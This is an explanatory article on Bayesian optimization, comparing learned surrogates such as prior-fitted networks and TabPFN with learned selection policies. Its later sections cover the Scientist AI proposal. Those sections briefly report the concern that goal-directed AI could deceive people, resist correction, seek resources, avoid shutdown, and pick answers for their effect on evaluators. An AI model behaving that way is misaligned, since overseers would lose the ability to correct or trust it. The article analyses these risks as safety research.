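# Learning the Surrogate or Learning the Selection Policy in Bayesian Optimization

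## How Bayesian optimization works and which parts can be learned

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best input to a function in few trials, when each trial is slow or expensive. The function might be the yield of a chemical reaction, which depends on temperature and ingredients, or the accuracy of a machine-learning model, which depends on its settings. The function has no known formula, so the only way to learn its value at an input is to run a trial. The method alternates between predicting the outcomes of trials not yet run, with a measure of uncertainty, and using those predictions to choose the next trial.

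Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, considers Bayesian optimization best suited to functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 continuous inputs. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, trace the method to prototypes by Kushner, Mockus and Zhilinskas. Jones, Schonlau and Welch made it popular at the end of the twentieth century, and the natural sciences took it up in the mid-2010s. Researchers have since begun to replace parts of the method with trained neural networks, but they disagree about which part to replace.

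### One catalyst campaign, step by step

In *Active learning streamlines development of high performance catalysts for higher alcohol synthesis*, Suvarna, Zou and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich used the loop to search for a catalyst that turns syngas, a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, into alcohols with two or more carbon atoms. Their catalysts mix iron, cobalt, copper and zirconium, so a recipe is a set of four proportions. Even with temperature, pressure and gas flow fixed, there were more than 175,000 possible recipes. They scored each recipe by its productivity, in grams of alcohol per hour per gram of catalyst.

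The loop starts from data. The team had 31 earlier measurements, all on catalysts that lacked one of the four metals, and the best scored 0.32.

The next component is the surrogate, a probabilistic model that predicts the outcome at untried inputs. The team fitted one to the proportions and scores in the data. For any recipe, including four-metal mixtures the team had never made, it returned a predicted productivity and an uncertainty.

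An acquisition function then turns those two numbers into a single score for each candidate recipe. A fully automatic loop tests the recipe with the highest score. The Zurich team instead used two acquisition functions, one favoring recipes likely to beat the current best and the other favoring recipes with the largest uncertainty. They picked six recipes per cycle by hand from the two lists.

In the last step, the new trial, the team made and tested the six catalysts, added the results to the data and refitted the surrogate. After five cycles and 30 catalysts, the best score had risen to 0.39, and the share of the variation in productivity that the surrogate accounted for had risen from 0.36 to 0.84.

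In a second phase, the team let the reaction conditions vary too. By the third cycle, the suggested gas flows were at or near the upper limit, which the researchers had set at 50,000 cubic centimeters per hour per gram of catalyst, so they doubled it. The best recipe, which scored 1.1, used a flow of 90,000, which the loop could not have proposed under the old limit. The whole search took 86 experiments in a space of roughly five billion possible combinations.

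People had therefore chosen the ingredients, the limits and the quantity to maximize before any algorithm ran. In *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, a review of automated materials research, Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) remark that defining this quantity sometimes matters more than choosing the algorithm.

### The surrogate: Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any data come in, two ingredients define it. The prior mean gives the expected outcome at each input, and it is often just a constant. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the correlation between the outcomes at two inputs, scaled by how much outcomes vary. A common kernel is

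$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which makes nearby inputs behave alike. The length scale $\ell$ sets what "nearby" means, and $s^2$ sets the size of the variation. Conditioning on the data then gives a normal distribution at every input. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k},$$

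where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the measured outcomes, $K$ holds the kernel values between the measured inputs, $\mathbf{k}$ holds those between the new input and the measured ones, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

For example, with $s = \ell = 1$ and a single noiseless measurement of 1.0, the predicted mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.10 at a distance of 0.1 from the measured input. At a distance of 1, they are 0.61 and 0.80. At a distance of 3, they are 0.01 and 1.00, almost the same as before the measurement.

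Adding the measurement noise to this prediction gives the posterior predictive distribution, the probability distribution of an outcome at a new input given a prior and the data so far. Software usually fits $\ell$, $s$ and the noise by maximizing the probability of the observed data. Other models, such as random forests and ensembles of neural networks, can serve as the surrogate if their uncertainty estimates are reliable enough to guide the choice of the next input.

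The prior affects where the search goes because, far from the data, the prediction falls back to the prior mean. A high prior mean makes unexplored regions look promising, and a low one keeps the search close to its early successes. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a campaign to grow strontium titanate films in which the researchers reset the prior mean before each trial to a random value between the worst and best results so far. The changing predictions moved the search out of mediocre regions without any change to the acquisition function. The team obtained high-quality films after 44 growth runs.

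### The acquisition function: three formulas and one random draw

Write $y_{\text{best}}$ for the best result so far and let

$$z = \frac{\mu(x) - y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma(x)},$$

the predicted gain measured in standard deviations. $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. The three classic acquisition functions are

$$\text{PI}(x) = \Phi(z),$$

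$$\text{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z),$$

$$\text{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x).$$

Probability of improvement (PI) is the chance that the new trial beats the current best. Expected improvement (EI) is the average gain over the current best, where a trial that falls short counts as a gain of zero. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted mean, and the user sets the size of the bonus through $\kappa$. Many programs subtract a small margin $\xi$ from the predicted gain in PI and EI, so that only a gain above the margin counts.

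Thompson sampling draws one complete function at random from the surrogate's distribution and tries the input where that function is highest. An input's chance of being selected therefore equals the probability, under the surrogate, that it is the best input.

Suppose the best result so far is 1.0 and two candidates remain. The surrogate predicts 1.05 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.9 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For A, $z = 1$, and expected improvement is 0.05 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.242, or about 0.054. For B, $z = -0.25$, and expected improvement is −0.1 × 0.401 + 0.4 × 0.387, or about 0.115.

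| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 0.84 | 0.40 | A |
| Probability of improvement, margin 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | B |
| Expected improvement | 0.054 | 0.115 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 0.3 | 1.065 | 1.02 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 1.15 | 1.70 | B |

A will probably beat the record, but only by a little. B will probably fail, but when it succeeds it beats the record by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.06 for A. Probability of improvement selects A because it doesn't depend on the size of the gain, while expected improvement takes the size into account and selects B. Thompson sampling would select B a little more than a third of the time if the two outcomes are independent.

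None of these rules is wrong. The predictions are the same in every row of the table, but the next experiment differs because the rules have different aims. A laboratory that must show some progress by Friday has reason to try A, while one with a long campaign ahead has reason to try B.

Yu and colleagues put the point in general form. Let $u$ be a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible collection of results. The acquisition function is then the expected utility after trying $x$:

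$$\alpha(x \mid \mathcal{D}_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathcal{D}_{t+s}) \mid \mathcal{D}_t, x\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data after $t$ trials and $s$ is the number of further trials that the calculation takes into account. Probability of improvement corresponds to $s = 1$ and a utility of one for any new record and zero otherwise. For expected improvement, $s$ is again 1 and the utility is the amount by which the record rises. Rules that look only one trial ahead are called myopic, and nearly everyone uses them. Looking further ahead means predicting future results, the refitted surrogate and the choices that would follow, and the computation is often intractable even for two steps. Yu and colleagues think the effort can pay off when the budget covers only a handful of trials.

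The utility can ignore how good an outcome is. For example, the uncertainty rule in the Zurich campaign scored recipes by predictive variance alone, so it sent trials wherever the surrogate was least certain. Researchers usually call a loop with such a rule active learning. According to *Accelerated design of nickel-cobalt based catalysts for CO2 hydrogenation*, active learning has the same workflow as Bayesian optimization, but it aims for an accurate model of the whole design space instead of the single best point. In the first phase at Zurich, 17 of the 30 catalysts came from the uncertainty rule and 13 from expected improvement.

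Choosing measurements only to reduce uncertainty can also lead to a very good solution. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report a search for perovskite oxide catalysts that started from 30 measured compositions and added ten more chosen this way. With the resulting model, they found a composition that needed the lowest excess voltage of the 40 oxides in the study.

### Keeping score: regret

Researchers compare methods by their regret, the gap between the best possible outcome and the best outcome found so far. If $f^*$ is the maximum of the function and $x_t^+$ is the best input found after $t$ trials, the regret is $f^* - f(x_t^+)$. A catalyst laboratory cannot compute regret because $f^*$ is unknown, so researchers use it on test problems where the optimum, or a good approximation of it, is available.

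The ranking of methods can also depend on how regret is summarized. In its evaluation of a recent learned method, *IQS-BO* (Geminiani and Klein, 2026) reports both the regret at the last trial and the average regret over all trials. The average favors methods that find good inputs early.

### Where a neural network can go

A selection policy is any procedure that maps the data so far to the next input. Combining a surrogate with an acquisition function is one such policy, but it is slow because each new result requires refitting the surrogate and then searching for the maximum of the acquisition function, which typically has many local peaks. A neural network trained once in advance can do either job, or both, in a single pass. Researchers call this amortized computation. The four designs that use it differ in which job the network does and in its training objective.

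- A learned predictor with a fixed rule. Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023), in *PFNs4BO*, replace the Gaussian process with a prior-fitted network, a transformer trained on synthetic datasets to output the posterior predictive distribution. The hand-written formulas stay. The network's output lets the program compute expected improvement, probability of improvement or upper confidence bound exactly, and a conventional search finds the maximum.

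- A fixed predictor with a learned rule. Here the Gaussian process can stay, and a network takes over from the formula, giving each candidate in a finite set a score. Training such a network is awkward, because on a real problem nobody can say which next trial would have been the right one. Geminiani and Klein explain that these methods therefore learn from rewards, through reinforcement learning: the network tries choices during training, and those that lead to good results become more likely.

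- Both learned together. Maraval, Grosnit and Zimmer (2023), in *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes*, point out that earlier work had trained either the surrogate or the acquisition function, each on its own. They train a single transformer for both jobs, also with reinforcement learning, on data from related optimization tasks.

- The choice learned as a prediction. Geminiani and Klein train on synthetic functions, which a computer can evaluate at every candidate. The best candidate is then known, and picking it becomes an ordinary classification problem. Their network outputs, for each candidate, the probability that it is the best of the set, and the program tries the one with the highest probability. The network can work from the raw data alone or take a surrogate's predictions as an extra input.

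The last design falls between the two steps. Its network is trained to predict, with no reward for the result of a trial, but its prediction is very nearly the choice of what to try next.

### Why the choice of design bears on safety

Some researchers want AI for science that predicts without pursuing goals, because they worry that a very capable system with its own goals might deceive people or resist correction to reach them. The best-known proposal of this kind is Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say their trained component should forecast the consequences of actions but should not give answers in order to bring about some outcome.

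Choosing experiments looks like the second activity, since a catalyst campaign has an aim, acts on the world, and adjusts each action in light of the last. But a scientific AI that never helped choose experiments would be of limited use, and the proposal does not rule out such help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the proposal, describes a system that suggests experiments according to how much each would reduce uncertainty among competing theories, while people carry them out. The paper connects this step to Bayesian optimization.

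The two-candidate example shows why the design might matter. When a system pairs a learned predictor with a fixed rule, the criterion for choosing the next candidate is a line of code that anyone can read and change. Replacing expected improvement with probability of improvement makes the system try A instead of B without changing the network. A policy trained by reinforcement learning encodes its criterion across the network's weights, and the code contains only the reward used to train it.

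That is an argument for keeping the learned part predictive, but not yet a proof that doing so is safe. The complete loop still optimizes whatever its selection rule rewards, even if the network inside it only makes predictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for their own design cover misalignment that arises within the predictor, but do not stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent.

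## The case for learning only the surrogate

The most conservative of the four designs replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and keeps the hand-designed acquisition function. For this to work, a single network must predict well on functions it has not seen in training, from a handful of measurements, and give uncertainties that the acquisition function can use.

### Predicting a new function without retraining

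An ordinary neural network learns one function and must be retrained from scratch to model another. A Gaussian process needs only a few points of a new function, but it requires a lot of computation and its prior can be hard to design. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum et al., 2018) combines the two approaches by giving a neural network the measured points as input. The trained network can then model a new function from a new set of points without changing its weights.

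The survey *The Neural Process Family* (2022) describes the original architecture. An encoder network turns each measured pair of input and outcome into a vector. The model averages these vectors, so the order of the measurements does not matter and there can be any number of them. A decoder network then takes the average and a new input, and outputs a probability distribution for the outcome at that input.

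The network is trained on many functions. For each one, it receives some of the points as context and predicts the outcomes at the others, and training raises the probability it gives to the true outcomes. *In-Context In-Context Learning with Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) defines the goal as learning a map from sets of observed points to posterior predictive distributions.

Researchers paired such networks with a fixed rule from the start. *Neural Processes* (2018) used Thompson sampling to minimize functions of one variable, drawing the random functions from the network instead of a Gaussian process.

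### How a prior-fitted network trains

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, changed the source of the training functions. The researcher writes the prior as a program that generates artificial datasets, and the network trains only on those. Because the prior is explicit, they could prove what the network's predictions approximate. They called such a network a prior-data fitted network, or PFN.

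With a Gaussian process as the prior, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a set of inputs at random and computes the kernel value for every pair.
2. It draws one outcome for each input from the normal distribution that those kernel values define. This amounts to measuring a random function from the prior.
3. It hides the outcomes of some of the points.
4. The network receives the remaining points, $D$, and the hidden points' inputs. For each hidden point, it returns a probability distribution $q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.
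5. The program computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$, which is large when the network gave the true outcome a low probability. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and draws a new dataset.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, without the part that encodes word order. When it predicts a hidden point, it can use the visible data but not the other hidden points.

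This procedure needs only the ability to generate samples, while older approximations also need to evaluate probability densities under the prior, which can be hard. A researcher can therefore use a prior with no convenient formula, such as "the outcomes come from a random neural network of unknown size". However, in *PFNs4BO*, Müller and colleagues found that networks trained on 100,000 or fewer samples from a Gaussian process did not match its exact predictions, while those trained on 20 million or more matched them closely.

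### Why the loss leads to the Bayesian answer

Suppose that the hidden outcome is high in 70 percent of the synthetic datasets whose visible points look like $D$, and low in the rest. A network that gives "high" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. The loss is lowest at 0.7, the true frequency. This frequency is the posterior predictive probability, the chance of a high outcome given the prior and the visible data.

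The general argument is short. Write $p(\cdot \mid x, D)$ for the true posterior predictive distribution. Averaged over datasets from the prior, the loss is

$$\ell_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[H(p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)\big].$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is even for a perfect predictor, and it does not depend on the weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the network's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when $q_\theta$ equals $p$, provided some setting of the weights can produce $p$. Training does not require computing the Bayesian answer.

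The proof describes the minimum, but actual training stops somewhere near it. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining gap in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They built a prior with realistic table columns for which a slow sampling method could supply a trustworthy reference, and ran 24 sampling chains per task. The network came very close to the reference, and the small remaining gaps were mostly at dataset sizes that had been rare in training. The results of separately trained copies of a network also differed, especially in situations that were rare under the prior, and they still differed when the model was larger.

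### Bins and exact acquisition values

Neural networks are better at choosing among categories than at describing a continuous curve. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues therefore divided the range of outcomes into bins, each equally likely under the prior, and had the network assign a probability to each bin. The prediction looks like a bar chart with a smooth tail at each end for extreme values. With enough bins, it can approximate practically any distribution, including lopsided and two-peaked ones.

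The expected improvement formula from the previous section assumes a normal distribution, but with bins a simple sum replaces it. Leaving out the tails, which add similar terms,

$$\text{EI}(x) = \sum_i p_i\, g_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of bin $i$ and $g_i$ is the average gain over the record $y_{\text{best}}$ within that bin. A bin wholly below the record has a gain of zero. For a bin wholly above it, the gain is the bin's midpoint minus the record. If the record falls inside a bin running from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the gain is $(u_i - y_{\text{best}})^2 / 2(u_i - l_i)$.

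Suppose the record is 1.0 and the network assigns 50 percent probability to outcomes between 0 and 0.8, 30 percent to 0.8 to 1.2, and 20 percent to 1.2 to 1.6. The middle bin contributes 0.3 × 0.05 and the top bin 0.2 × 0.4, so expected improvement is 0.095. Probability of improvement is half of the middle bin's probability plus all of the top bin's, or 0.35. Both values are exact for the predicted distribution, even if that distribution is wrong.

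### The 2023 results

*PFNs4BO* was the first broad test of prior-data fitted networks as surrogates. It trained them on three priors: a simple Gaussian process, random neural networks, and a prior modeled on HEBO, a Gaussian-process method that had won a major optimization competition.

Müller and colleagues first optimized functions drawn from the HEBO-style prior to isolate the effect of the surrogate. They ran a conventional Gaussian process and a PFN on 1,000 functions at each of three input dimensions, with 50 trials per function.

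| Inputs | Gaussian process found the better point | PFN found the better point | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 239 | 555 |
| 2 | 144 | 154 | 702 |
| 10 | 169 | 171 | 660 |

The two surrogates performed about equally well, as one would expect if the PFN had learned to do the same calculation as the other surrogate. The PFN's average regret was slightly lower with one or two inputs and slightly higher with ten (0.124 against 0.110).

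The other tests used real problems, which involved tuning the settings of machine-learning models within 50 trials. The first benchmark, HPO-B, had 51 test tasks. On these, the HEBO-style network with expected improvement as the selection rule had an average regret of 0.053, compared with 0.075 for a standard Gaussian process and 0.057 for the best competing method. The team had tuned the prior on separate search spaces from the same benchmark. They also estimated that about a tenth of HPO-B's settings lacked a needed logarithmic scale, and added a correction step that they did not use elsewhere.

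Results on the other benchmarks were less clear-cut. On the 36 tasks of Bayesmark, the HEBO-style network did about as well as HEBO or slightly worse with the usual set of starting points. When the network started from a single point in the lower corner of the search space, it clearly beat every other method, which the team called surprising. On PD1, which covers tuning large neural networks, the network trained on random neural networks clearly lost to HEBO, while the HEBO-style network did better. The two networks differed only in their prior, so the prior accounts for the difference between them.

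Müller and colleagues also listed known weaknesses of PFNs. The networks tend to predict worse on data that is very unlikely under the prior, which the researchers considered less of a problem for Gaussian processes. PFNs predict each point separately, so they cannot supply the joint predictions that some acquisition functions need. Performance also seemed worse when the goal was something other than a model's accuracy.

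### Table models as ready-made surrogates

Since 2023, researchers have trained much broader PFNs on many kinds of synthetic tables. The best known is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. It was not trained for optimization, but the data in a Bayesian optimization campaign is also a table, with one row per trial.

In 2026, Rogers and Ponnada, two researchers at Amazon, tested this use in *Zero-Shot Bayesian Optimization with TabPFN*, with the public weights of TabPFN v2 unchanged. Each run began with at least ten random trials. At every later step, TabPFN took all results so far as input and predicted the outcomes of 5,000 candidates spread evenly over the search space. The program then tried the candidate with the best upper confidence bound at $\kappa = 1$ (mirrored, since they were minimizing).

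They ran this loop on all 16 HPO-B search spaces, for 430 matched combinations of search space, dataset and random seed. The table gives TabPFN's average lead after 50 trials in normalized accuracy, which is one minus the regret on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Compared with | TabPFN's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.046 | 0.033 to 0.060 |
| TPE, a common method based on density estimates | 0.038 | 0.027 to 0.050 |
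| Gaussian process, upper confidence bound, κ = 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.022 to 0.044 |
| PFNs4BO, HEBO-style prior | 0.020 | 0.009 to 0.032 |
| PFNs4BO, random-network prior | 0.017 | 0.009 to 0.027 |
| DRE, ranking networks trained for each search space | 0.008 | −0.002 to 0.020 |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 0.006 | −0.001 to 0.013 |

TabPFN tied with a Gaussian process that used expected improvement, so the study does not show that the learned surrogate finds better settings than a well-run conventional one. The main gain is not having to fit a model for each task.

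Rogers and Ponnada also compared TabPFN with ZeroShotOpt, a transformer that learned to optimize by offline reinforcement learning on the records of 12 Bayesian optimization methods. After 50 trials, TabPFN was ahead on 13 of the 16 HPO-B spaces and on all 11 shared scenarios of a second benchmark, YAHPO-Gym. ZeroShotOpt had trained on problems with two to ten inputs, and the three spaces it won were close to that range.

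TabPFN had no advantage over HEBO on YAHPO-Gym. Averaged over 14 scenarios, HEBO ranked first of four methods and TabPFN third, but no two methods differed by a statistically significant amount.

### When the rule matters and when it doesn't

In the Amazon study, Rogers and Ponnada checked TabPFN's calibration, meaning whether its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, before turning to the acquisition function. A 95 percent prediction interval should contain the true outcome 95 percent of the time. TabPFN's did so 94 percent of the time on HPO-B and 95 percent on YAHPO-Gym. Coverage was within ten percentage points of the target on 15 of the 16 HPO-B spaces and 84 percent on the other.

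They then kept TabPFN fixed and changed the selection rule. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so they used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rules out a difference larger than a set margin. With a margin of 0.01 in normalized accuracy, expected improvement was equivalent to upper confidence bound on HPO-B after 50, 100 and 200 trials. The two exceptions were Thompson sampling, which needed a margin of 0.018 after 50 trials, and a version of upper confidence bound computed directly from the bins, which needed 0.012 after 100.

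At a typical step, the top ten candidates under expected improvement and the top ten under upper confidence bound had none in common, but the two searches ended with about the same result.

Rogers and Ponnada attribute this to calibration, and they tested the explanation on TabDPT, another table model. TabDPT's 95 percent intervals contained the true outcome only 35 percent of the time, and the rules gave different results when used with it. After the researchers rescaled its uncertainty, coverage rose to 98 percent and the rules became equivalent again.

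This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters when uncertainty estimates are poor, but weaker evidence that it doesn't matter otherwise. About 80 percent of the HPO-B cases were saturated, with no variation between seeds, which leaves little room for any rule to stand out. With a margin of 0.005, expected improvement failed the equivalence test after 50 and 100 trials. In a YAHPO-Gym scenario on neural network design, expected improvement and Thompson sampling were significantly worse than upper confidence bound. The head-to-head table also contains a counterexample, in which the Gaussian process trailed TabPFN by 0.033 with one rule and 0.006 with another. The rule with the larger gap used $\kappa = 0.1$, a benchmark default that gives uncertainty very little weight.

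Rogers and Ponnada limit their claim to the tuning of machine-learning models, and results in other fields differ. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) comes mainly from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. The study replayed 15 finished campaigns in materials science and chemistry with 56 methods, most of them pairs of a surrogate and a rule. TabPFN was part of the top-ranked pair on both of the study's benchmarks, but it did best with upper confidence bound and probability of improvement on one and with expected improvement on the other. Gaussian processes, unlike TabPFN, also require a choice of kernel, and that choice mattered, since one kernel was the best on two campaigns and the worst on a third.

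A method tested by replay can only pick from experiments that the original team ran, and in four of the five campaigns in one benchmark, a Bayesian optimizer had guided that team. The study therefore does not claim that TabPFN would win in a live laboratory. In engineering design, *BOCoDe* (2026) found that Gaussian processes tied for best under three rules. TabICL, another table model, tied with them under two of the rules, and TabPFN ranked below both under all three.

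*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026), a study at King's College London, varied the surrogate and the selection rule separately on problems where approximate measurements that are easy to obtain supplement a few accurate ones. It compared four kinds of Gaussian process with eleven neural surrogates on nine tasks. The neural surrogates are not PFNs. Each one learns from the approximate data, is corrected with the accurate data and is retrained at every step. The study therefore gives more evidence about the relative importance of surrogate and rule than about networks trained in advance.

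The standard Gaussian process easily outperformed the networks on a smooth test function of two variables, but the networks did better on most of the molecular and materials tasks. The gap was largest in a search among 608 covalent organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. The best network ended with a regret of 0.41, compared with 6.55 for the standard Gaussian process.

Lee and colleagues then changed the selection rule on that task. Switching the Gaussian process from expected improvement to a greedy rule, which always tries the candidate with the best predicted mean, raised its regret only from 6.60 to 6.71. A neural surrogate had a regret of 0.88 with the greedy rule and 6.13 when its own uncertainty guided the search. On two other chemistry tasks, Thompson sampling beat the greedy rule for all eleven networks.

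They conclude that the surrogate matters more than the selection rule. That holds for the Gaussian process, but for the neural surrogate a poor choice of rule removed nearly all of the advantage. They also found that, on every task, surrogates with better-calibrated uncertainty tended to have higher regret.

This result and the Amazon study can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because calibration makes selection rules more interchangeable without making any of them good. A model that predicts the overall average for every candidate, with the overall spread as its uncertainty, is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between candidates. The Gaussian process in the crystal search behaved a little like that and gave about equally poor results under both rules. Good optimization also needs the surrogate to rank the candidates correctly.

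### Why engineers choose this design

Müller and colleagues compare training a PFN to writing the software for a Gaussian process, because both are done once and reused on every later problem. Their networks trained for less than 24 hours on eight graphics cards, and one network per prior then handled every search space with up to 18 inputs. Rogers and Ponnada report a median computing time of 4.4 seconds for a 200-trial run with TabPFN, against 633 seconds for HEBO. But TabPFN ran on a GPU and HEBO on CPUs, and TabPFN is 100 to 190 times slower on CPUs.

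Engineers can also change the rule without touching the network. Yu, Picard and Ahmed (2024), in *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems*, needed designs that satisfied limits on matters such as cost and safety. The released PFNs4BO software could not handle such constraints. They kept its network and changed the acquisition function to

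$$\text{CEI}(x) = \text{EI}(x) \times \prod_i P(\text{constraint } i \text{ holds at } x),$$

using the same network to predict the objective and every constraint. On 15 test problems, the method was about ten times faster than Gaussian processes, which need a separate model for each constraint, and it was better at finding designs that met the limits.

Researchers can write their prior knowledge explicitly into the program that generates the training data. For example, Müller and colleagues suspected that many tuning problems include settings with no effect, so they made 30 percent of the inputs in the synthetic datasets irrelevant. On the three largest HPO-B search spaces, this lowered the network's average regret from 0.103 to 0.091, though HEBO's was lower, at 0.070.

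They also let the user state a belief about where the best input lies. The user names an interval $I$ and a confidence $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the prior becomes

$$p(D \mid \rho, I) = \rho\, p(D \mid m \in I) + (1-\rho)\, p(D),$$

where $m$ is the location of the maximum. One network trained on many intervals and confidence levels can take any of them as an extra input. Such hints strongly improved the results on PD1. The team had based them on where the best settings lay across all 18 PD1 tasks, however, so a user without that knowledge should expect less.

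### What the design costs

The network predicts in one pass, but finding the input with the highest acquisition value still takes a search. In *PFNs4BO*, the program scores 100,000 random candidates at each step, then starts a gradient search from each of the best 100. The search time hardly matters when a trial takes hours, but it can matter when trials are quick. If the candidates form a short list, as in the materials replays, the program can score them all. Some researchers also train a PFN to approximate the acquisition values, as in *α-PFN* (2026).

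A wrong prior is the more serious problem. Hülskamp and colleagues split a PFN's error on real problems into three parts. Context error comes from having few data points, and even an exact Bayesian calculation has it. Amortization error is the difference between the network's prediction and that exact calculation, and more or better training can reduce it. Prior error arises because real problems differ from the synthetic training problems, and training longer on the same prior does not remove it.

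A Gaussian process can also have a wrong prior, but it applies its formula exactly to any data, while a PFN must extrapolate when given data unlike anything in its training. If the prior gives a situation zero probability, the network has no correct answer to approximate. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that a PFN's architecture alone does not guarantee consistent Bayesian predictions when the tasks change.

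*SelectPFN* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Melnychuk and colleagues that the influence of the prior in a PFN need not fade as data accumulates, the way it does in simple Bayesian models. Even a long campaign might therefore fail to correct a bad start.

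## The safety argument for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

So far the reasons for learning only the surrogate have been practical. The Scientist AI proposal adds a safety argument for keeping a learned system predictive. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the research organization LawZero, and his colleagues first presented it in February 2025, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues formalized part of it, giving requirements on training and a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system. They report no experiments.

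### Goals that nobody chose

They think the danger comes from goals that no designer specified. A language model learns to imitate people, and people have drives such as self-preservation. Developers then often reward the model for answers that human evaluators like, so training favors answers for their effect on the evaluators. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it reach that goal.

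*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. Bengio and his colleagues claim that dangerous agency needs all three, so removing any one prevents most ways of losing control. They want to keep the intelligence and remove the goals. As a second precaution, they would restrict the system's actions to giving probabilities.

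They define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes the two. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with log-likelihood, essentially the loss used for prior-fitted networks, has no such preference unless its designer arbitrarily counts one class twice in the loss. The 2026 mathematics builds on this idea of symmetry.

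### The Predictor, the scaffold and the guardrail

The trained component, the Predictor, takes a pair of statements $x$ and $y$ in ordinary language and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ that $y$ is true given $x$. Its target is the Bayesian answer

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior over ways the world might work and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records. This is the same kind of quantity as the surrogate's posterior predictive distribution, with statements in place of yields. A prior-fitted network receives each new dataset as an input, whereas the Predictor trains on one large fixed dataset.

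The data need special preparation because most text records what people say, which may be false. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The dataset would record that the company said this. The claim that the product is safe becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor must estimate its probability from all the evidence. Bengio and colleagues hope that this teaches the Predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating it. They list requirements for the data-preparation software but have no finished algorithm for it.

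They call the Predictor honest when its answers are calibrated and depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models it can represent. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example when it has little data.

The scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor. It selects the questions, calls other tools, and determines what to release. Since the scaffold may also call an untrusted agent, the whole system can be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

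The guardrail is a check in which the Predictor estimates the harm that an output or action would cause. Human designers specify a harmful event $H$. For a candidate answer $q$ in context $c$, the program computes

$$\Delta = \max\big\{0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})\big\},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of harm at 0.1 percent if the system stays silent and 0.3 percent if it answers. Then $\Delta$ is 1.10, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.5$ blocks the answer. A rise from 50 to 60 percent gives a $\Delta$ of only 0.41, so the same guardrail would let that answer through, although it adds far more harm in absolute terms. The measure suits rare disasters, and it assumes that staying silent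 is the safe default.

In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent in the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the program compares those estimates with preset limits before allowing the installation.

### Forecasting consequences without rewarding them

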